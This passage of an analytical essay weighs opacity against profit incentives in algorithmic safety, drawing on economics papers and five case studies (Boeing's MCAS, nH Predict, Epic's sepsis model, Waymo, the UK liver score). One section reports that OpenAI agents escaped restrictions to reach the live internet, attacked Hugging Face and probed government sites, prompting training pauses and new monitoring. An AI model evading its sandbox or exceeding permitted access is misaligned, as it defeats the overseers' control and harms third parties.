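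*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) distinguishes companies that can't pay for the harm they cause from companies whose victims don't sue. The difference matters for large accidents. If half of all victims never sue, a company still has some reason to keep a disaster small, because it pays half of whatever the disaster costs. But a company worth $1 billion goes bankrupt whether it causes $1 billion of harm or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to keep a $1 billion disaster from growing to $10 billion, for example by sending an update to ten hospitals before sending it to a thousand.

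Shavell (2005) adds that people who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause engage in dangerous activities too often. A start-up may launch a product that a richer company would not. A large company can imitate the start-up by putting the product in a subsidiary that owns very little.

### What managers can measure

Even a company that expects to pay for every death has to get its staff to prevent those deaths. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs that involve several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One example is the proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill for the test and neglect the pupils' curiosity, which no test measured.

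The same can happen to an engineer who divides her week between adding features and searching for rare fatal errors. Suppose she finds both equally tiring, and her manager can measure only the features. If he pays a bonus for them, every hour she moves from safety work to features raises her pay and takes no extra effort. If she cares only about pay and effort, even a small bonus will make her stop searching for errors completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

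Fatal risk is particularly hard to measure within a year. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a year and causes one death per 100 million miles on average, it has about a 90% chance of a year without a death. If the engineers halve the risk, the chance rises to about 95%. A manager therefore learns almost nothing from a year without deaths about whether the engineers made the cars safer, but can easily see whether the cars still need safety drivers.

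Koopman's *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022) describes financial pressures that can work against safety at companies developing autonomous vehicles (AVs). Venture capital may commit developers to a five-year timeline, which has so far proved far too short, and encourage them to remove safety drivers to show progress. Owners who plan to sell the company or take it public have a similar reason to put visible functions ahead of safety, because safety will soon be someone else's responsibility.

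Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, adds a corollary to the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target: "When a measure is not a target, it ceases to be optimized". Slee mainly discusses people who adapt to algorithms that rate them, but the corollary also applies to companies that build algorithms.

### Buyers who can't tell safe from unsafe

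A hospital that wants a safe system has to be able to recognise one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose a carefully tested system costs its developer $4.8 million and is worth $6 million to a hospital, while a hastily tested one costs $2 million and is worth $3 million. The hospital knows that half of the systems on sale are carefully tested, but not which half. A system is worth $4.5 million to it on average, so it will pay no more than that. The careful developers can't cover their costs and leave the market. The hospital ends up with a hastily tested system, although it would have paid $5 million for one it knew was carefully tested.

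A careful developer could distinguish itself by promising compensation for every fatal error, since the promise would cost it less than it would cost a hasty competitor. This works for failures that both sides can see, such as a car hitting a wall, but a guarantee against missed diagnoses is worth little if nobody discovers them.

Rudin saw a trend in medicine towards "blind acceptance" of black boxes and expected it to help companies sell more of them. Koopman warns that money spent on appearing safe can bring a good return. If a company hasn't committed to the industry's safety standards, outsiders may have to study its practices closely to tell whether it is safe or only appears to be.

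### Rivals who release first

Competition can make a worthwhile delay expensive. Suppose two developers can each release a system now or spend six more months making it safer. The table shows one developer's earnings in millions of dollars, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 80 | 40 |
| Company releases now | 110 | 60 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by releasing now. The same is true of the rival, so both release and earn 60. If both had waited, each would have earned 80, and fewer people would have died.

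OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has said that competition may lead it to change its safety requirements. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, quotes the company as saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

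Companies caught in such a race have good reason to want rules that bind everyone. OpenAI now says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have called for a slowdown. President Trump answered that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China, so governments can face the same competitive pressure not to slow down as the companies do.

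Developers who call for common rules may have motives other than safety. Slee points out that standards requiring expertise and investment also keep smaller competitors out.

### Drifting towards an accident

A company with patient investors and no rivals can still become less safe over time. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as operating within three boundaries: one beyond which it goes bankrupt, one beyond which its staff have more work than they can manage, and one beyond which it has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid exhaustion. Both tend to bring the organisation closer to an accident. Rasmussen thought that this kind of drift, more than a coincidence of separate mistakes, explained disasters such as Chernobyl.

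Suppose a hospital's software misses one dangerous infection per 1,000 patients, and a nurse who reviews its output catches nine in ten of these. With 500 patients a month, the hospital overlooks an infection about once every 20 months. If it drops the review to save money, it will overlook one about every two months. But there is a 61% chance that it overlooks none in the first month. If so, the review looks unnecessary, and someone suggests another way to save money.

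Unlike engineers assessing a bridge, people who rely on an opaque algorithm usually can't calculate how much safety margin is left, so they may not learn how little they had until a patient dies.

### How opacity earns money

Companies can also profit directly from opacity. Rudin argues that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a readable model replaced its own. Courts would probably not pay much for three rules about age, sex and past offences that a clerk could apply by hand. In her view, the companies that sell black boxes "are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions", and so have too little reason to design them carefully. She compares them with the credit rating agencies that helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate their mortgage investments, and other people lost money when the ratings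 were wrong.

Her argument is mostly about secrecy, so it applies less to a company that publishes a huge neural network, which then has no secret to sell even though the network is still too complex to follow. It also applies less to products such as driving software, where no short list of rules could do the job and buyers are paying for an ability they can't get otherwise.

Profits from secret models can also fund useful inventions. Rudin accepts that BreezoMeter might not have developed its air-quality model if it had been required to make the model transparent. She proposes paying the developers of readable models a lump sum and then releasing the models to everyone. That could work well for a simple risk score, but few funders could afford to buy out a robotaxi developer.

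### Why the combination is worse

A public health service that counts every death in full would run the $50 million tests whether its system is readable or opaque, because the deaths are a loss of $72 million. A company that counts only what it expects to pay would also test a readable system, since its 73% share of that loss is about $52.5 million. It would skip the tests only if the system is opaque.

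| | Developer counts every death in full | Developer counts only what it expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Readable system | Loss of 72 million, so it tests | Loss of 52.5 million, so it tests |
| Opaque system | Loss of 72 million, so it tests | Loss of 29.2 million, so it doesn't test and six more people die |

Real cases are less tidy than the example, because opacity and the profit motive can each cause harm alone. A public service can overlook a danger in a system it doesn't understand, and a company may skip tests on a readable system if it expects to pay for few of the deaths. But the example shows why the two can do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. The profit motive gives the company a reason to neglect safety, and opacity makes it harder to catch the company and make it pay.

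The profit motive can also lead a company to choose opacity. The company spends $50 million on tests if it chooses the readable system, and expects to pay $29.2 million in damages if it chooses the opaque one. If the systems are otherwise equally good and cost the same to build, the opaque one is $20.8 million cheaper for the company. A manager may choose it just because its expected cost is lower, without setting out to make the system opaque.

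### What keeps developers careful

Defenders of the industry can use the same figures to argue that a small risk of exposure may be enough to change the company's decision. The company saves $20.8 million by skipping the tests on its opaque system. If it expects $400 million in future profits from its hospital contracts, and would lose all of it if the hospitals found out, it would be better off running the tests once the chance of exposure passed about 5%. One angry former employee could create a risk of that size. The expected loss of business doesn't have to equal the full value of the lives at risk. It only has to exceed what the company would still save after paying for lawsuits.

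This is a strong reply for an established company with long contracts, but Koopman objects that many developers plan for a shorter term. Owners who intend to sell the company next year may expect any hidden dangers to be exposed after the sale, when the buyer would be the one to lose contracts. A well-informed buyer would pay less for a company with such dangers, but buyers may have as much trouble finding them as a hospital would.

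Courts could make up for untraced deaths by raising the damages for those that families do trace. If the company pays for only 40.5% of the loss, multiplying damages by about 2.5 would make it count every death in full. But to choose the right multiplier, judges would have to estimate the number of untraced deaths. Higher damages also have no effect on a company that is already unable to pay.

Opacity may even count against a company in court. Jurors may distrust a developer that can't explain what its product did, and legislators could make developers pay unless they prove the system wasn't at fault. The company's share of the loss could then be larger for an opaque system than for a readable one. The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that families have to prove fault.

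Insurance can help when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. If a company has to insure itself against $10 billion of harm, its insurer has a reason to charge careless customers more. But Shavell finds in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when insurers can observe it. When they can't, insurance makes companies less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents and the premium is the same however careful the company is. An insurer can't read a neural network, but it can check how the company tested it and whether it releases updates gradually. It is less able to judge the risk of new products that rarely kill, because it has few past claims to learn from.

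Many engineers would refuse to release a product they believed was dangerous, even if their company would profit from it. Professional ethics is especially useful for work that managers can't measure, because an engineer who cares about rare errors will look for them without a bonus. But Koopman thinks that good intentions still need checks inside the company and from government. Founders from consumer software, for example, may honestly believe that a car is safe once they have removed the bugs. Conscientious people can also drift towards an accident, as Rasmussen described, because each shortcut seems reasonable at the time.

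### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026 OpenAI accepted a delay for safety. It was training an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to search for information in a stored copy of the web. On 20 September the agent found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and sent queries to a public chatbot. According to the company's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that it restarted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on 1 October.

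It was the second such pause in three months. The first followed an attack in July by OpenAI's agents on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the security work after that attack as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring.

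Developers sometimes make sacrifices for safety. In September, OpenAI stopped far more than the run that had gone wrong, even though, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had told reporters a month earlier that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

The pause is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a company that cared only about its future earnings might have paused too. Condon describes pressure on AI companies from lawmakers and experts, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. A company can also spend a lot on safety in good faith and still not spend enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the September incident came after OpenAI had announced improvements meant to prevent such escapes.

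OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out when it needs stronger safeguards, lets the company's leaders approve or reject their safety advisers' recommendations. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) calls the policy a voluntary commitment, although European law requires leading developers to adopt a similar policy. During the pause, OpenAI itself argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue this sort of training.

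It probably also mattered that outsiders could detect some of what the agents did. Hugging Face could investigate an attack on its own computers, and the research firm Transluce found signs of other incidents that OpenAI hadn't confirmed. When a diagnostic system wrongly clears a patient, outsiders have no such evidence to find. The pause supports the argument from reputation for harms that others can discover, but it is weak evidence of what a company would do about deaths that could be discovered only from its own records. The pause also ended within two weeks of the incident, whereas a developer of medical software might need to delay a release by a year.

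### Doctors, hospitals and states have bad incentives too

Patients who avoid a company's software still face bad incentives. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend operating. A hospital may send people home early because it needs the beds, and an army may hide its mistakes from the public that pays for it. People often don't know how far money has influenced their own judgement, so this influence can be as hard to see as anything inside a neural network. The developer's software should therefore be compared with real surgeons and officials, who aren't impartial either.

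Sometimes patients will be better off with the software even though its developer exaggerates its safety. Suppose surgeons operate needlessly on 40 of every 1,000 patients, partly because they are paid per operation. A company sells software for a fixed yearly price, so it gains nothing from an extra operation. It advertises that hospitals using its software operate needlessly on only 10 patients in 1,000, when the true figure is 25. The company has misled the hospitals, but 15 fewer patients in every 1,000 have a needless operation.

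Software often adds a new bad incentive to an existing one. An insurer that saves money by refusing care may prefer a system that predicts short stays, and a developer that wants the contract has a reason to supply it. The insurer can then blame the software for its refusals. A patient who suspects a surgeon of greed can ask another surgeon, but a second hospital may run the same software as the first.

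The comparison with surgeons is a good objection to rejecting software just because someone profits from it, but it is less helpful to a company that wants hospitals to rely on its word. Where surgeons have had bad incentives, hospitals and regulators have tried to check their work, for instance by reviewing medical records and asking colleagues for their opinions, and the same reasoning supports checking the developer's work.

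### A bad motive and a safe product

Suppose independent testers have confirmed that a medical system is safe, but the company made it safe only because it feared lawsuits. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant thought such conduct had no moral worth, but the customers still paid a fair price. The company's patients have likewise received what they were owed, and banning the system to express disapproval of the company would harm them.

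A company's motive still helps predict what it will do next. If it would have sold the system despite bad test results, its patients are safe only as long as lawsuits remain a threat. A company that cares about patients for their own sake is more likely to test the next update even if no one would check. But motives are hard to observe, and good ones don't remove the pressures on a company. A well-meaning developer that is about to run out of money may put patients at greater risk than a greedy one with a long contract and a strict insurer.

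## Five cases that separate opacity from bad incentives

The hypothetical company that skipped its $50 million tests had both an opaque system and a financial reason to neglect safety. Real systems don't always have both. Boeing could read the software that crashed its planes, and a public body that sells nothing runs Britain's liver allocation score. Comparing such cases with opaque commercial systems gives some idea of how much harm comes from opacity and how much from bad incentives.

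### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The plane's larger engines sat further forward than on older 737s and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to lower the nose when a sensor showed it was too high.

The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, which is how a single failed sensor helped cause the Lion Air crash in October 2018. Less than five months later, much the same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

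Boeing's engineers could understand how MCAS worked because it was conventional software that followed conditions they had written. In 2015, one of them asked colleagues whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The software was opaque to pilots because of secrecy. Boeing got permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots learned that it existed only after the Lion Air crash.

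After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that competition with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs, protect its schedule and avoid anything that would require pilots to train in a simulator. Airlines dislike paying for that training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots needed it. The FAA might have required the training if a new system had been conspicuous in the manual.

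Boeing also had a warning from its own simulator testing in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees who knew about the test were supposed to represent the FAA inside the company, but the House staff found that they never reported it.

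The commercial pressure is well documented, but it is only part of the explanation. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including poor maintenance and a badly calibrated replacement sensor. After that crash, the FAA, which doesn't sell planes, estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. The agency still let the 737 MAX fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

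Telling pilots about MCAS wasn't enough either. Airlines knew about it by the time of the Ethiopian crash, and the crew switched off the motor MCAS used to move the tail. By then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. MCAS was dangerous because it relied on one sensor. Boeing's engineers could have changed that years earlier, and did change it after regulators grounded the plane.

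In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. The House staff's account of managers' motives is partly interpretation, though Boeing's emails and contracts support much of it.

### nH Predict and the Lokken case

nH Predict estimates, among other things, how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, has worked for the insurer UnitedHealthcare since 2019, and the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide federal health insurance, mainly to older Americans. The government pays these companies a largely fixed sum for each member, so they save money when a stay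 is shorter.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a class action that several families filed in November 2023.

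In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the families allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict override patients' doctors. They say the software compares each patient with a database of six million others. They also allege that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined staff who departed from the prediction. When patients and doctors asked for the software's reports, the families say, employees refused because the information was proprietary.

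The best-known allegation is that more than 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed. The families make it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but haven't yet proved. Even if it is true, it covers only the patients who appealed, who may have had the strongest cases, so it doesn't establish the "90% error rate" that many people online attribute to the algorithm. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but they take that figure from a study of a different type of insurance.

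UnitedHealth denies all of this. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) says the 90% figure appears to come from data about the whole market. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. Only about 122 physicians may deny it, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. According to the memorandum, the coordinators use the predictions to plan for the patient's return home and to help choose when to review whether care should continue.

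Even on the company's account, the software could affect how long patients receive care, because a denial requires a review. Suppose each review carries a 5% risk of a wrongful denial. A patient reviewed three times has a 14% risk of at least one wrongful denial, and a patient reviewed six times has a 26% risk. If a short prediction leads coordinators to review a patient earlier and more often, that patient's risk rises, even though a physician makes every denial. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

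In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He let two claims about breach of contract go ahead because UnitedHealthcare had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He also excused the families from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal. They had alleged that the insurer issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few patients whose appeals got near the end so that none would reach a court.

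Judges have to assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't show that any of them are. It also narrowed the dispute to who made the decisions. Because UnitedHealth had promised decisions by people, it could lose even if nH Predict's forecasts were excellent, and it could win despite poor forecasts if physicians did decide. To recover money, the families don't have to prove that anyone's health suffered. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), their lawyers propose to measure the loss partly by how much customers overpaid for insurance that didn't include the promised reviews.

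On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must also hand over its projections of savings on post-acute care, the records of its internal AI Review Board, and the performance evaluations of the staff who make recommendations about care. But Elkins didn't require it to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the software, because she wasn't persuaded that they mattered to a contract dispute. The families may therefore learn how much UnitedHealth hoped to save but still be unable to test whether the predictions were accurate.

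The case is moving slowly. UnitedHealth missed the original 30 March deadline for producing the documents, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that its lawyers blamed the volume of records going back nearly nine years. In September Elkins allowed the company to add a new defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts, according to a minute entry from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). Her May schedule, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and a trial could begin around December 2027. These dates may have changed. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth did what the families allege.

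*Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides figures that don't depend on the lawsuit. It draws on internal documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. According to a summary filed with the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, the period when it began using nH Predict. But naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and an insurer that hires a company to control costs may deny more care whatever software that company uses.

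The federal health department's inspector general then studied June 2024 requests for admission to nursing facilities in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care medicine, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of the appeals. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that its own figure was 99.7%.

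Out of 1,000 requests, these insurers would deny 120. Patients would appeal about 22 of those denials and win about 21, so at least 17% of all denials would be reversed if challenged. Nobody knows how many of the other 98 would also be reversed, so the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, since a doctor may have sent missing records with the appeal, but a rate of 99.7% is hard to explain by paperwork alone.

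These figures may not be evidence against nH Predict. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the software for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. If so, people working without it issued denials that the company almost always reversed. That would suggest that an insurer with a reason to deny care can wrongly deny it without an algorithm. If UnitedHealth's account is wrong, the software may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

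### Epic's sepsis warnings

Epic sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, and the software included a model that warns of sepsis. Sepsis can kill within hours, and early antibiotics save lives. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes.

Epic kept the details of the model confidential, but it was a form of logistic regression, a method that multiplies each factor, such as a temperature or a test result, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone with the weights could have followed how it reached a score. The model was therefore opaque mainly because Epic kept those details secret, although people often cite it as a warning about black-box AI.

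Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with the patients' outcomes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, about 7%.

One measure of such a model is how often it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic reported between 76% and 83% in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues found 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 64%. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Of the cases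 it caught, only 183 were patients whom doctors hadn't already given timely antibiotics.

Epic answered that hospitals have to adjust the model to their own patients before using it, and that the study hadn't taken this into account. That would explain some of the gap. The two groups also defined sepsis differently, which is likely another reason. Epic's definition relied partly on when doctors began treatment, so a model could score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspected an infection.

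Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than chance, when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of the model's apparent foresight seems to have come from the actions of doctors who already suspected an infection.

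A weak model can still help if it makes people act sooner. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients either to usual care or to a group whose doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic model's alerts. Patients in the alert group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more of the following month alive and out of hospital. MetroHealth had pharmacists ready to respond to the alerts, which many hospitals don't have.

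In 2022 Epic overhauled the model. It adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and told hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but Epic made them only after the model had been in use for years and a hospital with its own records and researchers had published a test of it. Epic's other customers could have run the same test, but most hadn't.

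Nobody has established how many patients, if any, died because of the original model. Doctors still examined patients who triggered no alert, so a missed warning wasn't necessarily a missed diagnosis. Epic's motive is also less clear than Boeing's. Epic benefited when hospitals adopted its tools, and the news site STAT reported in 2021 that the company had given some of them financial incentives to do so. But there is no public evidence that anyone at Epic knew the model would perform so poorly elsewhere. A public hospital that tested a model only on its own patients could have made the same mistake.

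### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars use large neural networks to recognise their surroundings and predict what other road users will do, so even its engineers can't fully follow every decision. Waymo also has a strong commercial interest in expanding. Based on opacity and incentives alone, one might expect a poor safety record.

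Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They used crashes up to January 2025 and matched the human figures by city and type of road.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at junctions, with any injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
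| Vehicles colliding at junctions, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |

The last interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but later data supported the estimate. Waymo has since reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

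The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. But it would be hard for the company to invent the whole result. Developers have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car regulator, and people in the other vehicle can call the police or claim on insurance. Waymo also studied 25.3 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re and found 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have produced. The reduction was still 90% compared with people driving recent models. This answers part of Koopman's complaint that comparisons with the average driver include old cars, though Swiss Re was Waymo's partner in the study, not an outside auditor.

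The record on deaths is less informative. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths over that distance, they could still be deadlier than human drivers.

Good averages also hid particular faults. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after some had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers. Nobody was hurt, and the company had already corrected the fault. In October NHTSA opened an investigation because a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then counted 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo cars, recorded by cameras on the buses. Some happened after the company had updated the software to prevent them. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars.

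In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened another investigation. The child ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the collision, while an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That comparison comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver. If the model is accurate, the software responded well once the child appeared, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly past a school as children were arriving.

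The overall figures are very good despite these incidents. The incidents resemble a far milder version of Koopman's hypothetical, in which robotaxis kill children near schools.

### Britain's liver allocation score

NHS Blood and Transplant, a public body, allocates donated livers in the United Kingdom. Since March 2018 it has ranked most adults on the waiting list with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. It publishes the formula, which uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Nobody earns more when one patient gets the liver instead of another.

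For each patient, the formula estimates

score = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it

and counts only the next five years. The liver goes to the patient with the highest score. Previously, doctors at each transplant centre had more freedom to choose among their own patients.

The five-year limit can put young people at a disadvantage, as an invented example shows.

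| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival in the next five years without a transplant | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Expected survival in the next five years with a transplant | 4.7 years | 4.3 years |
| Score | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Total years of life gained from a transplant | 30 | 12 |

The older patient gets the liver although the younger one would gain far more years from it. One argument for this is that the older patient is likely to die sooner, while the younger one may still get another liver later. But if older and sicker patients keep joining the list, the younger one may keep losing to them. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 couldn't score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were.

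*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, traces the problem largely to the five-year limit. Most people who receive a liver survive for most of the next five years, so estimated survival with a transplant doesn't differ much between patients. The ranking then depends mainly on who would die soonest without one, and age counts heavily in that estimate.

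*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes another flaw. Other things being equal, the formula predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than patients without cancer, which lowered the cancer patients' scores. The mistake resembles the one about asthma and pneumonia, but here the designers had published a readable formula, and hospitals still used it for years.

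NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme by pointing to fewer deaths on the waiting list. Both sides could be right, because a rule can save more people overall while treating some groups badly. Publishing the formula didn't prevent the unfairness, but it let outside doctors and computer scientists find the causes and say which parts should change. The families of young patients who died waiting can point to the five-year limit, while Lokken's family can't point to anything similar in nH Predict.

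### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Who could follow the system | Who gained from its use | How outsiders checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing's engineers, but not pilots | Boeing | Flight recorders and company documents, after two crashes |
| nH Predict | Its developer, to an unknown extent | UnitedHealth | Results of appeals, and documents that a judge ordered the company to produce |
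| Epic's sepsis model | Epic | Epic | One hospital's patient records |
| Waymo | Nobody completely | Waymo | Crash reports, insurance claims and cameras on school buses |
| Liver score | Anyone who read the formula | No company | The published formula |

The liver score was transparent and wasn't built for profit, but it still disadvantaged some patients, so removing opacity and the profit motive wouldn't be enough to make a system fair. The 737 MAX is the clearest example of commercial pressure contributing to deaths, and Boeing's engineers understood its software. Waymo's cars have the best record of the five, although their software is the hardest to follow. Complexity alone is therefore a poor guide to which of these systems did harm.

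Secrecy fits the cases better. Boeing kept MCAS out of the manual, Epic didn't publish its model, and UnitedHealth's staff allegedly refused to release nH Predict's reports. In each case, the people relying on the system had to accept someone else's account of it. But a company can choose secrecy for commercial reasons, so these cases can't fully separate it from bad incentives.

The cases also differ in how easily outsiders could get evidence without the owner's help. When a Waymo car passes a school bus, the bus's camera records it, and Waymo can't prevent the school district from counting these incidents. The Michigan researchers already had the patient records they needed to test Epic's model. Investigators quickly learned what was wrong with MCAS, but only because planes carry flight recorders and 189 people had died. The families suing UnitedHealth have spent three years trying to find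 out what nH Predict did, and they need a judge's order for each step.

This supports the fourth premise of the argument against black boxes, that evidence from makers with a stake in the result isn't good enough unless someone independent secures it. Epic's figures were wrong by a wide margin, which could have happened without anyone lying. The cases give less support to the third premise. Waymo profits from deployment as much as any company here, but its incentives may be fairly good because other people can see its mistakes. A serious crash would be public within hours and could threaten the whole business.

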